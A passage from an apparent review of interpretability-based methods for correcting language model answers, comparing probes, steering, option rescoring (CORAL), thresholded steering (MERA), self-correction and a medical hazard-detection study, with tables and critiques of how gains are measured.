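The probe's AUROC of 0.94 was measured on answers that the researchers had supplied, which are easier to judge than what the model is about to write, so it need not imply a gain of more than 4 points. On CommonsenseQA, a similar detector in Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 for supplied answers and only 0.688 for the model's own.

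### Scoring each option separately

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report much larger gains with a method that leaves the residual stream alone. The model reads the question once with each answer option attached. A small network, trained with an answer key, takes the model's vector for each option and predicts how far the option's probability is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. CORAL then corrects the probabilities:

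new p_j ∝ max(p_j + γ · r_j, 0)

Here r_j is the predicted error for option j, minus the average over the options, and γ sets the strength. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and the r values are −0.10, 0.15, −0.02 and −0.03. With γ = 1, the new probabilities are 0.35, 0.55, 0.08 and 0.02, so the second option replaces the first as the most probable.

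The table compares ordinary few-shot prompting with CORAL. The training questions came from MMLU for the first row, and from CommonsenseQA and RACE, a reading comprehension test, for the other rows. No training questions came from the last four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 64.2% | 73.2 → 74.2% | 50.8 → 54.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7 → 74.4% | 84.7 → 85.0% | 70.5 → 72.2% |
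| RACE | 61.4 → 74.9% | 58.4 → 71.0% | 55.7 → 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9 → 73.5% | 64.3 → 74.4% | 54.2 → 63.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4 → 63.2% | 49.8 → 65.4% | 48.0 → 62.8% |
| HellaSwag | 81.2 → 82.4% | 77.6 → 81.4% | 76.4 → 82.0% |
| Math-MC | 44.9 → 45.7% | 56.8 → 58.0% | 40.0 → 43.7% |

The models answered every question, and accuracy rose in all 21 comparisons. Calibration usually improved too. On MMLU, for example, Mistral's ECE fell from 18.5% to 3.3%. Inference-time intervention, which Miao and colleagues tested as a baseline, left accuracy unchanged on RACE and lowered it by 2 to 7 points on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

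CORAL shows that these models' vectors can be used to get better answers, but it is less clear that the models had already computed those answers. The extra network learned from thousands of questions with known answers, so it could have learned something about answering them itself. Its gains on benchmarks it had not trained on make this less likely to be the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to train the same network on vectors from an unrelated text model.

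CORAL's gain also depends on how good the baseline is. It is about 10 to 17 points on RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, but no more than about 3 on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. If the baseline on the first three compares the probabilities of whole option texts, it will favour common phrases over unusual ones, whatever the question. CORAL could then gain a lot by correcting this preference, and asking the model for the letter of an option might achieve much of the same improvement.

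Miao and colleagues report net accuracy, but not how many correct answers CORAL made wrong. Even strong steering in one direction can move some responses the other way. When Che and Li steered Gemma 2 2B towards refusal, 197 of its 400 responses changed from an answer to an abstention, but 13 changed from an abstention to an answer.

### Deciding when to steer

Steering with a fixed strength may help on some questions and do harm on others. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) proposes mechanistic error reduction with abstention (MERA), which adjusts the strength each time. "Abstention" here means leaving the model unsteered. The model still answers every question, so coverage doesn't change.

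MERA trains a linear probe to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability of the correct label. If the predicted error is at or below a threshold α, MERA does nothing. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the vector h that brings the prediction down to α:

change in h = (α − w·h) / ‖w‖² · w

where w is the probe's weights. If the predicted error is 0.7, α is 0.4 and w has length 1, MERA moves the vector by 0.3 against w.

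Because a lower predicted error need not mean a better answer, MERA checks candidate thresholds against an answer key on a separate set of calibration questions. It accepts a threshold only if accuracy rises by more than

√(ln(2K / δ) / 2N)

where K is the number of candidates, N is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted risk of error, which Hedström and colleagues set to 0.01. With 10 candidates and 500 questions, the gain would have to exceed 8.7 points. If no threshold passes, the model runs unsteered. Hedström and colleagues report that MERA corrected errors without degrading performance across several datasets and families of models, and did better than existing steering methods.

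This safeguard would prevent the loss of accuracy that Miao and Ungar saw when they steered a model that was rating and solving a problem in one response. But it covers only net accuracy, and only on questions like those in the calibration set, so the edit could still make some right answers wrong.

A single direction for "error" is also limited in what it can correct. Suppose a model answers A to one question when the correct answer is B, and answers B to another when the correct answer is A. The edit has to raise B in the first case and A in the second, but it pushes along the same direction both times. Later layers might turn that push into a different correction for each question, but the probe's training doesn't ensure this. A shared direction should work best when the errors have a common cause, such as a preference for one letter or a tendency to repeat popular misconceptions. CORAL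 avoids this problem by scoring each option separately.

### Asking the model to try again

A model can also correct some of its errors without any internal edit. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions, then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second one. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The gain involved no training on an answer key, and it didn't come from random resampling, because Gemma always chose its most probable next token.

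Kumaran and colleagues tested the gain with McNemar's test, which compares the changes in each direction:

χ² = (G − F)² / (G + F)

where G again counts the answers that became right and F those that became wrong. The net gain of 3.7 points means that G − F is about 267. With the reported χ² of 202.3, G + F must be about 350. Gemma therefore corrected roughly 310 answers and spoiled roughly 40. This is a real improvement in correctness, though it still left more than four in five of the original errors uncorrected.

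Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it recognised an error, it changed the answer 97% of the time. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the error. Recognising a wrong answer is evidently a different ability from knowing a better one.

An earlier study found a stored confidence rating in the vector at the line break after the answer. That vector also contained a little information about whether the model would succeed in correcting a wrong answer. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe at that position predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 which new answers would be correct. Gemma's stated confidence and other output signals did no better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77.

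Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on this vector, but only to test error detection. They replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which almost abolished Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original vector at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. They didn't test whether editing the vector makes the second answer more accurate, so the rise to 79.2% was an effect of the prompt.

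### When a good probe doesn't produce good answers

The strongest evidence against correcting models through internal interventions comes from a medical task. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards, yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers tried four ways of using this apparent knowledge to improve responses. The fourth steered the model's activations along the average difference between hazards it had detected and hazards it had missed.

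| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Editing medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Editing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching at a layer chosen with the logit lens, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| The same, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Detected-minus-missed direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
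| The same, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues counted changes in both directions, which shows that the concept edits did more harm than good, and at least as much harm as editing random concepts. The last method did best, with a net gain of 15 hazards. At strength 1, a random direction gained 7 hazards and lost 7, the same net result as the learned direction. At strength 5, the random direction had a net loss of 6, while the learned direction had a net gain of 10. There is no random comparison at strength 10.

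Even the gain of 15 may not be a gain in accuracy. The main results don't include steering's effect on the 256 harmless messages. A direction built from detected and missed hazards could partly represent a general tendency to flag messages as hazardous, much as Gemma 3's steering vector changed how often the model answered. Fifteen extra false alarms, about 6% of the harmless messages, would cancel the gain.

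Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 points between what Qwen knows and what it does, but this subtracts a detection rate of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, and the two measure different things. The probe's score also has a simpler possible source. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that recognised only who wrote the message would already have an AUROC of

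(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83

The probe did better than that, but its AUROC was already 0.954 at layer 3, where it was probably picking up wording more than medical judgement.

The output measure is doubtful too. A program searched each response for keywords and often missed advice written in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the apparent misses may have been adequate responses. Some of the apparent corrections could likewise be only changes in phrasing.

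The sparse autoencoder edit had no effect at all, which is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but an edit that was too weak, or that the software never applied, would give the same result. The study shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee a useful intervention, but it doesn't establish that Qwen had near-perfect medical knowledge and failed to act on it.

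Reading a signal also seems easier than acting on it to make a model abstain. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) used a probe for whether the model could reach a right answer to decide when to steer it towards "unknown". In three models, this produced 2 to 13 percentage points more abstentions on uncertain errors than steering on every question, with equal harm elsewhere. When transferred to another model, the probe kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance accuracy, while the steering vector kept only 30% to 79% of its effect.

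### Evidence that the output neglects

An intervention can correct an answer when the model has usable evidence for a better one but its normal output does not reflect that evidence. The next table compares the studies with the standards for a gain in correctness.

| Study | Accuracy on the same questions | All questions answered? | Changes counted both ways? | Answer key needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
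| Halawi and colleagues | up 10 points in GPT-J, little change in GPT-NeoX | yes | no | only for a toy task |
| Cho and colleagues | up about 4 points in Qwen2-7B | not reported | no | yes |
| Miao and colleagues | up 0.3 to 17 points | yes | no | yes |
| Hedström and colleagues | must rise on calibration questions | yes | not part of the guarantee | yes |
| Kumaran and colleagues | up 3.7 points, from prompting | yes | about 310 gained, 40 lost | no |
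| Basu and colleagues | 15 more hazards found, harmless messages unknown | yes | for hazards only | yes |

Halawi and colleagues' result for GPT-J supports the condition best. They used the lens to show that a better answer was available before they removed any heads, and the heads they removed were the ones promoting the false label. One would also expect the condition to hold on TruthfulQA, because its questions invite confident misconceptions. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true, the probability it gave to "yes" was no better than chance on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.48, while their internal detector reached 0.93. The two performed about equally well on three ordinary benchmarks, so an edit would have less neglected evidence to use there.

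Other results fit less well. False examples lowered GPT-NeoX's score by more than 16 points, and deleting its late layers recovered less than one point. Agarwal and colleagues' correction of minus signs worked in Llama but not in Phi-4. Either GPT-NeoX and Phi-4 lacked usable evidence or the edits failed to reach it, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The condition can never be wrong if "usable" just means that some intervention succeeded in using the evidence. Testing it would require measuring the evidence before the edit. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and an earlier lens reading or a probe fitted on other questions favours the right answer on 40 of them. If the edit corrects 20 answers, most of those should be among the 40 if the condition holds. If only about 8 are, as one would expect by chance, the edit is working in some other way, perhaps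 by correcting a general bias or adding knowledge from the answer key. None of these studies reports that comparison.
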